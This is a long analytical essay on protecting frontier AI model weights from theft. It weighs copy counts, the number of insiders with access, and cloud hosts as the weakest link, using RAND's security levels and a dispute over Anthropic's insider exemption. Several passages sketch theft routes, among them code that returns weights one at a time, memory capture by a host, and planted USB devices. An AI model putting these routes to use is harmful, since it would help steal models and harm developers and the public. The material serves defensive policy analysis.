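Merging Larkfield with Dunmore halved the number of developers but left all 2,000 replicas running. People who think the number of copies sets the risk see this as the weakness of the merger argument. A thief needs only one full copy, so a developer has to protect all of them. On this view, developers can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies in fewer places and knowing where each one is.

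In 2024, RAND recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems as part of SL2, the level meant to stop most professional opportunists. It called this "a critical component" because many other controls depend on it. Money spent on the main system doesn't protect copies outside it, and a security team can't encrypt a copy it doesn't know about, see who has opened it, or notice when somebody moves it.

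Weights also suit this approach because a company can, in principle, find every file that contains its model. RAND's report on research ideas contrasts weights, which a developer can centralize, with ideas, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### The forgotten copy

RAND lists stealing an additional, less secure copy as one way to bypass the main security system. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as a team's backup or a copy researchers put on their own server, but the security team either hasn't heard about them or hasn't spent much on protecting them. Others stay behind by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy a researcher meant to delete.

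Suppose 30 of Larkfield's researchers each copy the finished model to a shared research server for an experiment, and ten of them forget to delete it. Larkfield then has its 1,012 copies for serving customers, its 40 checkpoints, and ten more copies that nobody has listed. Those ten are less than 1 percent of the total, but they could easily account for most of the risk if the research server has weaker passwords and no alarm for large transfers.

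Old checkpoints lose value as the model improves, but some are more useful to a thief than their age suggests. A checkpoint saved just before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests has most of the finished model's ability, and the thief wouldn't need to remove the refusals.

Encryption reduces the problem. If a developer encrypts the weights on disk and keeps the keys in a separate system, someone who finds a stray encrypted file can't run it. But the software that runs the model has to decrypt the weights, and a researcher who saves them from a running program, as people do when they are in a hurry to try something, may end up with an unencrypted file.

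RAND's examples of stray copies come from outside AI. Someone stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs that held records on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. The laptop turned up later with the data intact. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It contained security patrol routes, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. Several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. RAND describes attackers breaking in and exploiting the copy in only one of the cases it lists under this heading, that of Uber's backups.

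These cases are good evidence that organizations lose track of copies, even when they have strong reasons not to. They are weaker evidence that thieves look for stray copies of model weights, which are much larger than a spreadsheet of personal records. But large amounts of data have also been exposed by accident. In 2023 Microsoft made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that opened more storage than intended. That is 19 times the size of Larkfield's two-terabyte model.

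### What SL2 and SL3 require

RAND's rules on copies become stricter with each security level.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights may be | Mainly in the data centers of standard cloud companies | Only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices | A small number of centrally managed locations, on machines not shared with other organizations |
| Making another copy | No specific rule | The system blocks copies that break the rules, or the security team regularly searches for them | Several people, including a key executive, approve each request; no more than 20 people can make copies |
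| Records | A log of which accounts opened the weights, and when | A log of every sensitive action, which nobody can edit | Monitoring and a record of each authorized copying |

At SL2 the developer can either prevent stray copies or search for them. Searching is easier to introduce because it doesn't interfere with anyone's work. But if Larkfield searches once a week, a copy made just after a search can go unnoticed for seven days, and a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could take the whole two terabytes in under half an hour. A weekly search is therefore a reasonable way to clean up copies that researchers forgot to delete, but it is unlikely to stop a thief.

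A search for files that match the original would also miss compressed copies. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits. Compressed this way, Larkfield's model would take up about 500 gigabytes, a quarter of its normal size. Researchers make such versions for ordinary reasons, so the security team has to track every version worth stealing.

SL3 goes further because it has to deal with insiders, who can copy the weights on purpose. Employees can no longer copy them at will, and instead work through software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading the whole file. RAND acknowledges that this would disrupt research, because many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging and for studying how models work internally, give users full access to the weights.

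When Larkfield wants to open a new data center, several people, including someone like the chief information security officer, would have to approve copying the model weights to it. They would approve a fixed number of copies in advance, since no executive could sign for each replica that a company starts and stops as demand changes. For example, they could approve up to 100 replicas for a new site in a single decision, and the hundred-and-first would be a violation that Larkfield's monitoring should detect.

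RAND doesn't specify how many locations count as "a small number". It allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, so it doesn't require a single location. RAND also leaves unclear whether a location is a building or a managed storage system, which might extend across several buildings. Larkfield's four data centers could therefore count as one location or four.

The physical rules apply to each building, so their cost rises with the number of sites. For SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, routine searches for unauthorized devices, and frequent sweeps for intruders, for example every hour. Hourly sweeps at Larkfield's 12 sites would come to 288 a day, or about 105,000 a year. RAND also recommends that the developer or a high-end security firm guard the machines, rather than the building's owner.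 A developer that rents space in shared data centers, where the landlord controls the doors, would have to negotiate this at each one.

Another SL3 rule is hard to reconcile with the way developers now sell their models. If the weights are in a cloud, RAND calls for them to be on a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. Standard AWS doesn't qualify. Yet Bedrock offers Claude through regions in 20 countries, most of which can only be ordinary AWS. RAND says that its levels are not a compliance standard and that a company may reach the same protection another way, but a developer that serves customers from ordinary cloud regions would have to show that it had done so.

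The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, which include searching for stray copies. They differed on the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They agreed more readily on which measures belonged at each level than on which contributed most. Tracking copies therefore has broad support, but there is no expert consensus that it matters more than, for example, a program to detect insider threats.

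RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls, adapted from a catalog published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, against 31 attack vectors it considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months, whereas in 2024 it had warned that some SL5 measures might take years. If other controls depend on knowing where the copies are, as RAND said in 2024, a developer has to find stray copies early in that period.

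Some of the advice in a separate RAND guide to AI security would help a company keep track of its models, but some would add copies of them. RAND recommends a central inventory of the models a company has in production. That would help Larkfield's security team keep track of its main model, but it would leave out the ten forgotten research copies, which aren't in production. It would also list models rather than individual copies. RAND also recommends regular backups of the weights in secure locations, both to help prevent theft and to allow recovery. It is hard to see how a backup prevents theft, since it gives a thief another file to take. Larkfield already has the finished model on disk at 12 sites, so a thirteenth copy would protect it against little except a mistake or an attack that wiped the other 12.

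### Confining weights to known places

Some researchers want to keep weights in a few places to make AI agreements easier to verify, which is a separate reason from preventing theft. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Many agreements would depend on how a model is used after release, such as whether it runs only with certain safeguards. To check that, inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

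Scher and Thiergart thought it promising to keep the weights inside a data center with strong security and then monitor that data center closely. Monitoring is worth little without the security, because inspectors could watch every request at Larkfield's 12 sites and learn nothing about a stolen copy running elsewhere. For this purpose, one missing copy is as bad as a hundred, and a developer that can't say how many copies it has can't offer other countries any assurance.

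Monitoring known sites would be simpler than it sounds. Inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start immediately if they agreed on access, but were less hopeful about finding secret data centers and preferred to track chips from the factories onward. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch.

Tracking chips would help less against a thief than against a government that wanted to train a large model in secret. The small and medium-sized facilities that concerned Scher and Thiergart have perhaps 5,000 chips, whereas one replica of Larkfield's model could run on eight. A criminal group could plausibly get eight chips without anyone noticing. Once a copy has been stolen, counting buildings or chips is unlikely to find it, which is another reason to focus on the places where the weights are supposed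 to be.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule on where companies could store weights. Like SL3, it required companies to keep weights apart from other companies' data. But limiting where a company keeps its weights doesn't limit how many copies it can have. Larkfield could presumably have run 9,000 replicas instead of 1,000 under such a rule, as long as they were all in permitted places with the right safeguards.

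There is a good argument for regulating where sites are located and not how many there are. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. Such an agency may be able to send officers to the building or gain access through a new law. One site in such a country could therefore add more risk than several in countries where the agency would have to break in, and a count of Larkfield's sites would not show this difference.

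### Why developers spread their copies

The obvious objection to centralizing is that developers couldn't do it and still serve their customers. Larkfield can't go from 1,000 replicas to 100 without turning most of its users away or making them wait. RAND assumes that a commercial model must always be available online, and says this limits how far a developer can isolate it. Even at SL5, where RAND wants weights on a network with no outside connection, it makes an exception for the copies that serve customers.

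Demand explains the number of replicas better than the number of sites, since all 1,000 replicas could be in one building if it were large enough. Developers use several sites partly because they take chips and electricity where they can get them, and partly because a power failure would shut down the whole service if it ran at only one site.

Another reason to have more sites is that requests take time to travel. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between Cape Town and Ireland, roughly 10,000 kilometers apart, takes at least a tenth of a second. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice that delay. It matters more in a spoken conversation, or when a program calls the model 200 times in a row, which would add 20 seconds. For most written uses, a developer could serve distant customers from far fewer sites than it has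 now.

Rules about where data may go are harder to avoid. Some customers are required by law or contract to keep their data in a particular country or region, and a model that processes the data has to be there too. This is one reason cloud providers let customers restrict their requests to an area such as the European Union or Japan. But a customer who needs processing inside the European Union needs only one site there, not one in every member state. If Larkfield's customers had such requirements in four places, it would need at least four of its 12 sites. National rules, or a government that wanted a private installation, would raise that minimum.

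So the number of sites could be reduced, though not to one. The strictest facilities could likewise be used for some work, but not all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running models at SL5, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

Defenders of centralizing can distinguish replicas that the security team tracks from copies it has lost track of, which is a better answer than asking developers to serve fewer people. Each of Larkfield's 1,000 replicas runs approved software on a known machine. Larkfield can see which service account loaded it and how much data leaves the server, and the weights in the chips' memory disappear when the server shuts down. The ten files on the research server have none of these protections and stay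 there until somebody finds them. Adding 1,000 more tracked replicas might well be safer than adding one more untracked file.

This answer is convincing, but it changes the view it defends. If tracked replicas matter much less than stray copies, the total number of copies is a poor measure of the risk. A developer with 9,000 replicas and no stray files could be safer than one with 100 replicas and a careless research team. The number of sites is a better measure, because guards, locks and inspections have to work separately at each site even when every copy there is tracked.

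The answer also assumes that the developer can track its replicas, which is doubtful when they are on a partner's cloud. AWS may keep a complete record of the copies of Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic has no access to the servers or their logs. Larkfield could list every copy in its own four data centers. For the other eight, it would have to rely on the two cloud providers to tell it how many copies they had made, where they kept them and whether they had deleted the old ones.

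## The view that the number of people with access sets the risk

People who think access sets the risk start from the fact that a developer could list every copy of its weights, guard every building and still lose the model to an engineer with permission to open the file. Someone has to load the weights, adjust the model, repair the servers and decide who else may do these things, and a thief can bribe, threaten, deceive or hack any of these people. On this view, Larkfield's 1,000 replicas matter less than the 150 employees who have access.

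### Why people may be the main route

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, so most of those who agreed worked on other parts of security or on AI. The experts disagreed about many other questions, and their answers varied widely on how feasible it was to bribe, pressure or plant an employee.

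Outsiders can also take over an engineer's account or laptop and then do whatever the engineer can do. RAND expects measures against disloyal staff to work against these impostors too. In a survey that RAND cites, one in five organizations had lost control of an account in 2021 through spearphishing, the use of deceptive messages written for a particular person. For $400 a month, criminals could rent a phishing service that got past two-step logins.

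According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach some of OpenAI's internal systems. The researchers didn't need any employee to cooperate. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

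Recruiting an employee to help steal weights may also be easier than it sounds. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, explained that a skilled recruiter makes up a story that fits an employee's values rather than asking them to betray those values. An employee who thinks everyone should have access to AI might hear from someone who claims to campaign for that. One who worries about safety might believe they are helping a journalist report on what a model can do. The recruiter may start by asking for small favors that seem harmless and later threaten to report them. Nevo called this a numbers game. No organization trying to steal the weights can recruit every employee, so a developer is safer if fewer employees have access to them.

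He also did the arithmetic. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees wouldn't steal the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 percent, so there is almost a two-thirds chance of at least one theft. The general formula is:

chance of a theft = 1 − (chance that one person stays honest)^(number of people)

Nevo doubted that any chief executive knew 50 people well enough to be 98 percent sure of each. The result depends heavily on that figure, as the same formula shows for other values:

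| People who can copy the weights | 98% sure of each | 99.9% sure of each | 99.99% sure of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% | 3% |

Adding people raises the risk in every column, which is the core of this view. But 300 people who are each 99.9 percent reliable pose a smaller risk than 20 who are each 98 percent reliable. A developer that vets and supervises its staff well could therefore give many more people access than a careless developer does and still be safer.

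The 98 percent figure is probably too low for real employees. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. If each of them had a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights, a theft would be almost certain. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case, though some may have gone undetected. Nevo called the estimate somewhat simplistic. He gave no time period, and a 2 percent chance per year is a much higher risk than 2 percent over a career. The formula also assumes that everyone who tries to steal the weights succeeds, and it leaves out well-meaning employees who type their passwords into a fake login page.

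### Low tens or hundreds

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people a developer should authorize to access model weights. Some strongly asserted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others answered that such a cut wasn't necessary, feasible or justified.

The objections that a cut in access is unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified each need a different reply. If a cut is unnecessary, other controls must already stop a disloyal employee, and a team of testers with employee logins could check whether they do. If it is infeasible, the lab couldn't do its work with so few people having access. If it is unjustified, the lab could manage, but the lost research would outweigh the added security. That depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. RAND's report doesn't record who held which opinion. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees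 worked at frontier AI companies. They knew best how many people need access for the work, but they would also have been subject to the restrictions.

Nevo thought hundreds of people were far too many to have access to the weights, but he also said that hundreds need it to do their jobs, including the people who develop models, build the infrastructure and study how models work internally. His solution was to let most of them work through restricted software that prevents them from copying the weights.

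Suppose Larkfield cut the number of people with access from 150 to 30. At 99.9 percent confidence in each person, the chance of a theft under the formula would fall from 14 percent to 3 percent. The other 120 would have to ask the 30 to run their experiments. The 30 would be busy and might start running colleagues' code without reading it, which would give the 120 some of their access back.

RAND's limits for SL3 fall between the two camps. At SL2 the whole development team may have access. At SL3 up to 100 people may run any code on the weights, provided that the amount of data they can take out is capped. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on a computer cut off from all networks, in a room where storage devices cannot be brought in or out. Up to 20 may make copies. RAND doesn't specify whether one person can count toward several limits, so the maximum number of people with access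 could be anywhere from 100 to 170.

SL3 also requires that access permissions expire unless someone renews them. Sensitive actions must wait for a security review, which RAND admits may cause significant delays. No outside service may have access to the weights, a rule that is hard to reconcile with selling a model through a partner cloud.

Other SL3 rules should increase a developer's confidence in each person. The developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells them that it monitors what they do with the weights, and it trains all staff to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. This kind of supervision gets harder as the group grows. Larkfield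 would need 300 screenings a year for 150 people, compared with 60 for 30 people.

A list of authorized people can also leave out some who matter. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may give certain staff "break glass" access for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. The people who have it may work in system operations, the legal department or even law enforcement, and it may include every encryption key that protects the data. RAND was particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many of the other defenses. Some of these departments also know little about technology, which makes them easier to attack, so a lawyer could be a better target than a researcher who uses the weights every day.

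An attacker can also cause an emergency. RAND describes intruders disrupting an important service so that staff hurrying to repair it connect outside devices to a network that should stay isolated. The same trick could presumably get someone to use emergency access. RAND's SL5 measures ban alternative ways in and systems for recovering lost keys, so a company that follows them risks locking itself out of its own data.

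### Four groups that "access" can mean

People who argue about how many employees have access often count different groups. Someone may have permission to read the weights, to run code on machines that hold them, or to change the system that grants permissions. Others have no permissions but can physically reach the machines. RAND has rules that apply to each group, though it doesn't divide people this way.

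Suppose that of Larkfield's 150 employees with access, 30 can read the weights, 100 can run code and 20 administer the access system. Another 240 technicians, guards and cleaners can enter the machine rooms at its own four data centers. The table leaves out the partner clouds.

| Group | People at Larkfield | What a thief in this group could do | RAND's SL3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read the weights | 30 | Copy the file and get it out of the company | At most 50, on an isolated network; at most 20 may make copies |
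| May run code on machines that hold the weights | 100 | Write a program that extracts the weights | At most 100, with a cap on output |
| Can change the access system | 20 | Give themselves or an accomplice permission | A second person must approve changes to sensitive code; no maximum number |
| Can physically reach the machines | 240 | Take a drive or attach a device | Two locked doors or checkpoints, and regular sweeps; no maximum number |

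Someone who can run code on the weights may be able to read them too. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that returns a single weight when given its position. An engineer could run it repeatedly until it had returned all of them. If Larkfield lets its 100 researchers run any code they like and doesn't limit the output, it effectively has 130 people who can read the weights.

The 20 administrators are easy to overlook because they may have no permission to open the weights. But they can give themselves that permission, or weaken the logging that would catch someone else. From SL2 upward, RAND's list of actions a developer must restrict and record treats any code or settings that affect the system's security as sensitive. An outsider trying to take over one account would probably do better with an administrator's than a researcher's.

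People who work in the machine rooms can pose a risk even without a login. RAND warns that in most cases someone with physical access to a system can get useful access to its data, even if the data is encrypted, by planting a device that waits until a legitimate user unlocks it. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into sells for $180, and a cleaner could swap one in without knowing anything about AI. The attacker would still have to find the weights and get them out, so a cleaner adds less risk than an engineer who can open the file. Counting both simply as "people with access" hides that difference.

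RAND's experts may have been talking about different groups too. RAND says they disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. If access means reading the weights, Larkfield's number is already in the low tens, but if it also includes running code and administering permissions, the number is several times too high. The dispute over Habryka's estimate for Anthropic came from the same confusion about what counts as access.

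### What is known about real numbers

Nevo's "hundreds" is the closest thing to a count from someone who had interviewed the labs' security staff, but it is a weak basis for any precise claim. He named no company and didn't separate people who could copy the weights from people who could only run code on them. He was also speaking in August 2024, so the figure is more than two years old.

Reuters reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and that anyone who could open it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described this as a long-standing worry among some employees. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't hold all of its code, that it doesn't hold critical details of its models, including the weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate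 repositories with strict access controls.

If that is accurate, the number of OpenAI employees who can read its code is a poor guide to how many can steal its weights. The Hacktron researchers reached the shared repository in July, but by OpenAI's account it contained no weights. An intruder could still use the code to learn how internal systems work and whose account to target next. Reuters noted that the repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI did not say in its statement how many people can access the places where the weights are stored.

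### Anthropic's exemption for insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements for insiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a level of weight protection called the ASL-3 Security Standard once the company can't rule out that a model has certain dangerous abilities. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard, Anthropic dropped the requirement that it be able to stop theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". It called these employees "sophisticated insiders" and described the change as minor.

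Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted that it was minor. Anthropic hadn't explained what the phrase covered, and he couldn't tell what fraction of employees had such access or could get it. He guessed that it meant anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff. At Larkfield, it would cover at least the 130 people who can read the weights or run code on them.

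Anthropic's reason was that theft contributes little to the two dangers that trigger the standard. One is a model that helps amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is a model that can do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and the company argued that the risks from such a model don't depend on theft.

Greenblatt disagreed on both points. Someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to amateurs. A model that could replace junior researchers might also speed up AI research considerably, so a less careful or hostile developer would gain a lot from a stolen copy. He added that the standard has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, and some of those may be far more capable than Opus 4. In a later comment he granted that there was a defensible case for the weaker rule on weapons, but he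 still thought it too weak for models that automate research.

His objection about criminals bears most directly on the number of people with access. The standard was still supposed to protect the weights from organized cybercrime, and Greenblatt pointed out that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. That fits RAND's decision to group criminal gangs with insiders at SL3. But a criminal with a stolen password may be logging in from an unfamiliar computer and may not have the physical security key, whereas a disloyal engineer has an approved computer, the key and a legitimate reason to log in. Anthropic could plausibly stop many criminals with stolen passwords without being able to stop a disloyal engineer.

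Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it wasn't meeting the old one, which would mean it had been breaking its own policy. He acknowledged other explanations, such as that Anthropic might have relied on temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. He also noted that other companies had made weaker commitments.

If the number of people with access sets the risk, the exemption loosens the standard as the risk rises. When Anthropic gives another employee access to systems that process the weights, one more person can try to steal them, and the standard doesn't require protection against that person. The exemption could also weaken a check inside the company. Greenblatt observed that one of the easiest ways for security-minded employees to judge their company's defenses is to ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Before the change,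 an engineer who found it easy would have had evidence that Anthropic was failing its own standard. Now it wouldn't count as a failure if that engineer had access to those systems.

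## The view that the least secure operator sets the risk

Larkfield could trust all 150 of its employees with access and still lose its model through one of its two cloud partners. Both keep complete copies of the weights behind controls that Larkfield doesn't run. A thief who can't get past Larkfield's defenses can try either cloud, and needs only one of the three companies to fail. On this view, the number of companies matters less than how well the least secure one protects its copies.

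In November 2025, Habryka applied this idea to Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, writing that an AI company's weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". Compute providers are the companies whose machines run the model. Two Anthropic employees replied under the post, and the argument that followed was about both security and what Anthropic had promised.

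### A ceiling set by the weakest operator

If every operator holds a full copy of the weights, and a thief can choose among them, the claim amounts to a simple formula:

security of the weights = lowest security level among the operators that hold them

Suppose Larkfield and one of its clouds are at SL3, and its other cloud is at SL2. Larkfield's model is then effectively at SL2. Raising Larkfield's own machines to SL4 wouldn't change that, and neither would leaving the better cloud. Larkfield could bring the model up to SL3 by leaving the weaker cloud or getting it to improve to SL3. Adding a third cloud would lower the model's level only if that cloud were below SL2. The formula is slightly broader than Habryka's claim, because it also covers a developer that is less secure than all of its hosts.

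The formula assumes that the thief can find the weakest operator and attack it. This is a fair assumption for a state agency that can spend a year studying its targets. But a criminal who has bought one stolen password can use it only at the company it gives access to, which may be an otherwise secure host with one careless administrator.

The formula also assigns each operator one level of security against every thief, which doesn't work when the thief runs the operator. Google's data centers may be much better than Larkfield's at keeping strangers out without being any better at stopping the Google executives in charge of them. Most of Habryka's argument is about this kind of thief, a host that steals from its own customer.

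### The case against Anthropic

The disputed promise comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025. Once a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to the text quoted in Habryka's post, these attackers included activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that attack broadly without singling out a target. Habryka took "corporate espionage teams" to include any such team at Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

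Anthropic had exempted two groups that might include the hosts. The first was "sophisticated insiders", an exemption it widened in May 2025. The second was about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Habryka and several people he consulted thought it highly unlikely that the second exemption covered the hosts. They reasoned that no government would be behind the theft, and that a team already inside the building wouldn't need an unknown flaw. They also thought that if Amazon and Google qualified, too many other organizations would qualify for the number to stay near ten.

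The point about unknown flaws is weak, because the exemption describes what a group can do, regardless of the method it uses. Google could plausibly develop an attack using unknown flaws, so it might be one of the ten even if it sent someone into the server room instead. The point about the length of the list is stronger, but it depends on how many organizations have that ability, which nobody outside them knows.

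Habryka next argued that the hosts had the weights in their ordinary data centers. He was probably right about Amazon and Google but premature about Microsoft, whose machines began running seven Claude models only in June 2026. This part of his argument is therefore stronger now than when he wrote it.

He also doubted that Anthropic could watch the hosts' cameras or see entry logs that the hosts couldn't alter. Even if it could, it would have to take the hosts' word for where the servers were and which rooms the cameras covered.

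He then argued that a senior executive at a host could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access. The executive might have staff edit the entry logs or redirect a request for a new server. Suppose Larkfield needs one more replica at a partner cloud. Normally the cloud's system picks a free machine, which then loads the weights. If staff instead send the request to a machine the team has prepared, the weights go straight to the thieves, and Larkfield sees an ordinary new replica. The team needs to do this at only one data center.

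The team would then have to get the weights out of the machine. Chips normally do their arithmetic on decrypted weights, so someone with physical access can try to copy the machine's memory or record the data moving between its parts. Habryka thought a competent team could do this without much difficulty. If the replica fits in one eight-chip server, the team needs only that server, but if it is spread across 72 chips, they would have to tamper with a whole rack.

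As evidence, he cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what confidential computing would require of data centers. He inferred that the data centers Anthropic used didn't yet meet those requirements. That is a reasonable guess, although a company can also recommend measures it already has in place.

Skeptics objected that Habryka hadn't examined the hosts' defenses. One pointed out that companies often rent machines from hosts they can't fully verify and rely on other controls to reduce the risk, such as the host's own program for catching disloyal staff. These hosts also run systems for classified US government work, so they should know how to build one. Another cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can log in and read a customer's data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

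These objections are persuasive about a single technician or administrator, who would have to get around controls that other people monitor, but less so about Habryka's executive, who could order those people to ignore the theft. The classified systems are also weak evidence about Claude, because Anthropic offers it through ordinary commercial regions too.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He didn't call this especially reckless, and he had long thought that Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically aggressive. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything.

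### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the clouds. According to Clinton, it had made no exceptions and had never said it would treat the clouds differently. He added that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

His answer rules out one version of the weakest-operator problem, in which Anthropic protects its own machines to ASL-3 and lets its partners do less. A passage from version 2.2, quoted in a chatbot's summary that Habryka posted, supports this answer. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards.

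Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's approval. If so, he said, Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 amendment dealt with the concern, and added off-the-record comments. This answered a different question, because the amendment changed which thieves the standard covers. It could exclude a host's executives from the promise without making the weights any safer from them.

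A general assurance can also fail to hold in a particular environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them. The filters were part of the ASL-3 protections, and they were missing from these platforms on the day Clinton wrote his reply. The gap concerned misuse, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's partners protect weights badly.

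Holden Karnofsky, the other Anthropic employee who replied, said the threat Habryka described was out of scope. He had looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support a broad meaning. He also thought the category made practical sense, because people with authorized access are hard to guard against wherever they work, and the company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. His main worry about models at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought Anthropic needed security that stopped most opportunistic attackers.

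Habryka answered that he had asked between five and 15 people, many with a background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that the exempt group would include 2,000 to 3,000 people, 20 to 60 times as many as the 50 to 100 that readers had expected. All of these figures are Habryka's impressions, and he didn't explain how he arrived at his estimate of the group's size. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would agree with him.

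Anthropic's wording elsewhere favors Habryka. Its explanation of the May 2025 amendment, reprinted in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That would be an odd way to describe thousands of people, many of them working for other companies. RAND's usage is less clear. A commenter who searched its 2024 report found a line about insider threats "(e.g., company employees)", which leaves room for others, but almost everywhere else RAND mentioned only employees.

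Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". He changed his answer because of that wording, which he said would cover a host's staff who can reach the machines but have no authorization. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said this wasn't his call and he didn't know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

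The three readings lead to different conclusions:

| Who is an exempt insider | What the promise covers at a host | Did Anthropic keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access (Habryka) | Everyone who works there | Probably not, according to Habryka |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process the weights (the policy's wording, read broadly) | Only people without such access | Yes, as far as executives and technicians with access are concerned |
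| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky's later explanation) | Everyone without authorization | Karnofsky thought so, and Habryka doubted it |

On Habryka's reading, and later Karnofsky's, the disagreement is a factual one about whether a host's staff could get the weights out. Anthropic could resolve it by describing its arrangements with the hosts, but Clinton had said he couldn't do that. Habryka still thought the exemption left hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. He was unsure of the number because he didn't know who at the hosts had authorization.

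### Would a host steal from its customer?

Karnofsky doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners with an executive's approval. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

Habryka agreed that it was unlikely. He put the chance at about 50 percent that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of the job, and at about 6 percent that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Neither number is based on data or inside knowledge of the companies. Multiplying them would be a mistake, because the 6 percent may already allow for the chance that no such team exists. The 6 percent is for attempts, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower. The estimate will be hard to check even after the year ends in November 2026, because a host that stole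 weights undetected would have no reason to tell anyone.

In a Twitter exchange, he described how a theft might come to look worthwhile. He imagined that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Anthropic's weights made this 10 percent more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. The theft would then be worth about 3 percent of the company's value (0.10 × 0.30). At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss would exceed that gain only if exposure cost the company more than 30 percent of its value. At a 50 percent chance, it would exceed the gain if exposure cost more than 6 percent.

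The result therefore depends mostly on how likely the thieves are to get caught, and Habryka's figure for that seems low. Using a stolen model commercially would involve many engineers, any of whom might talk. A small team that only studied the weights for ideas about Claude's design could keep the theft secret more easily, but it would gain less.

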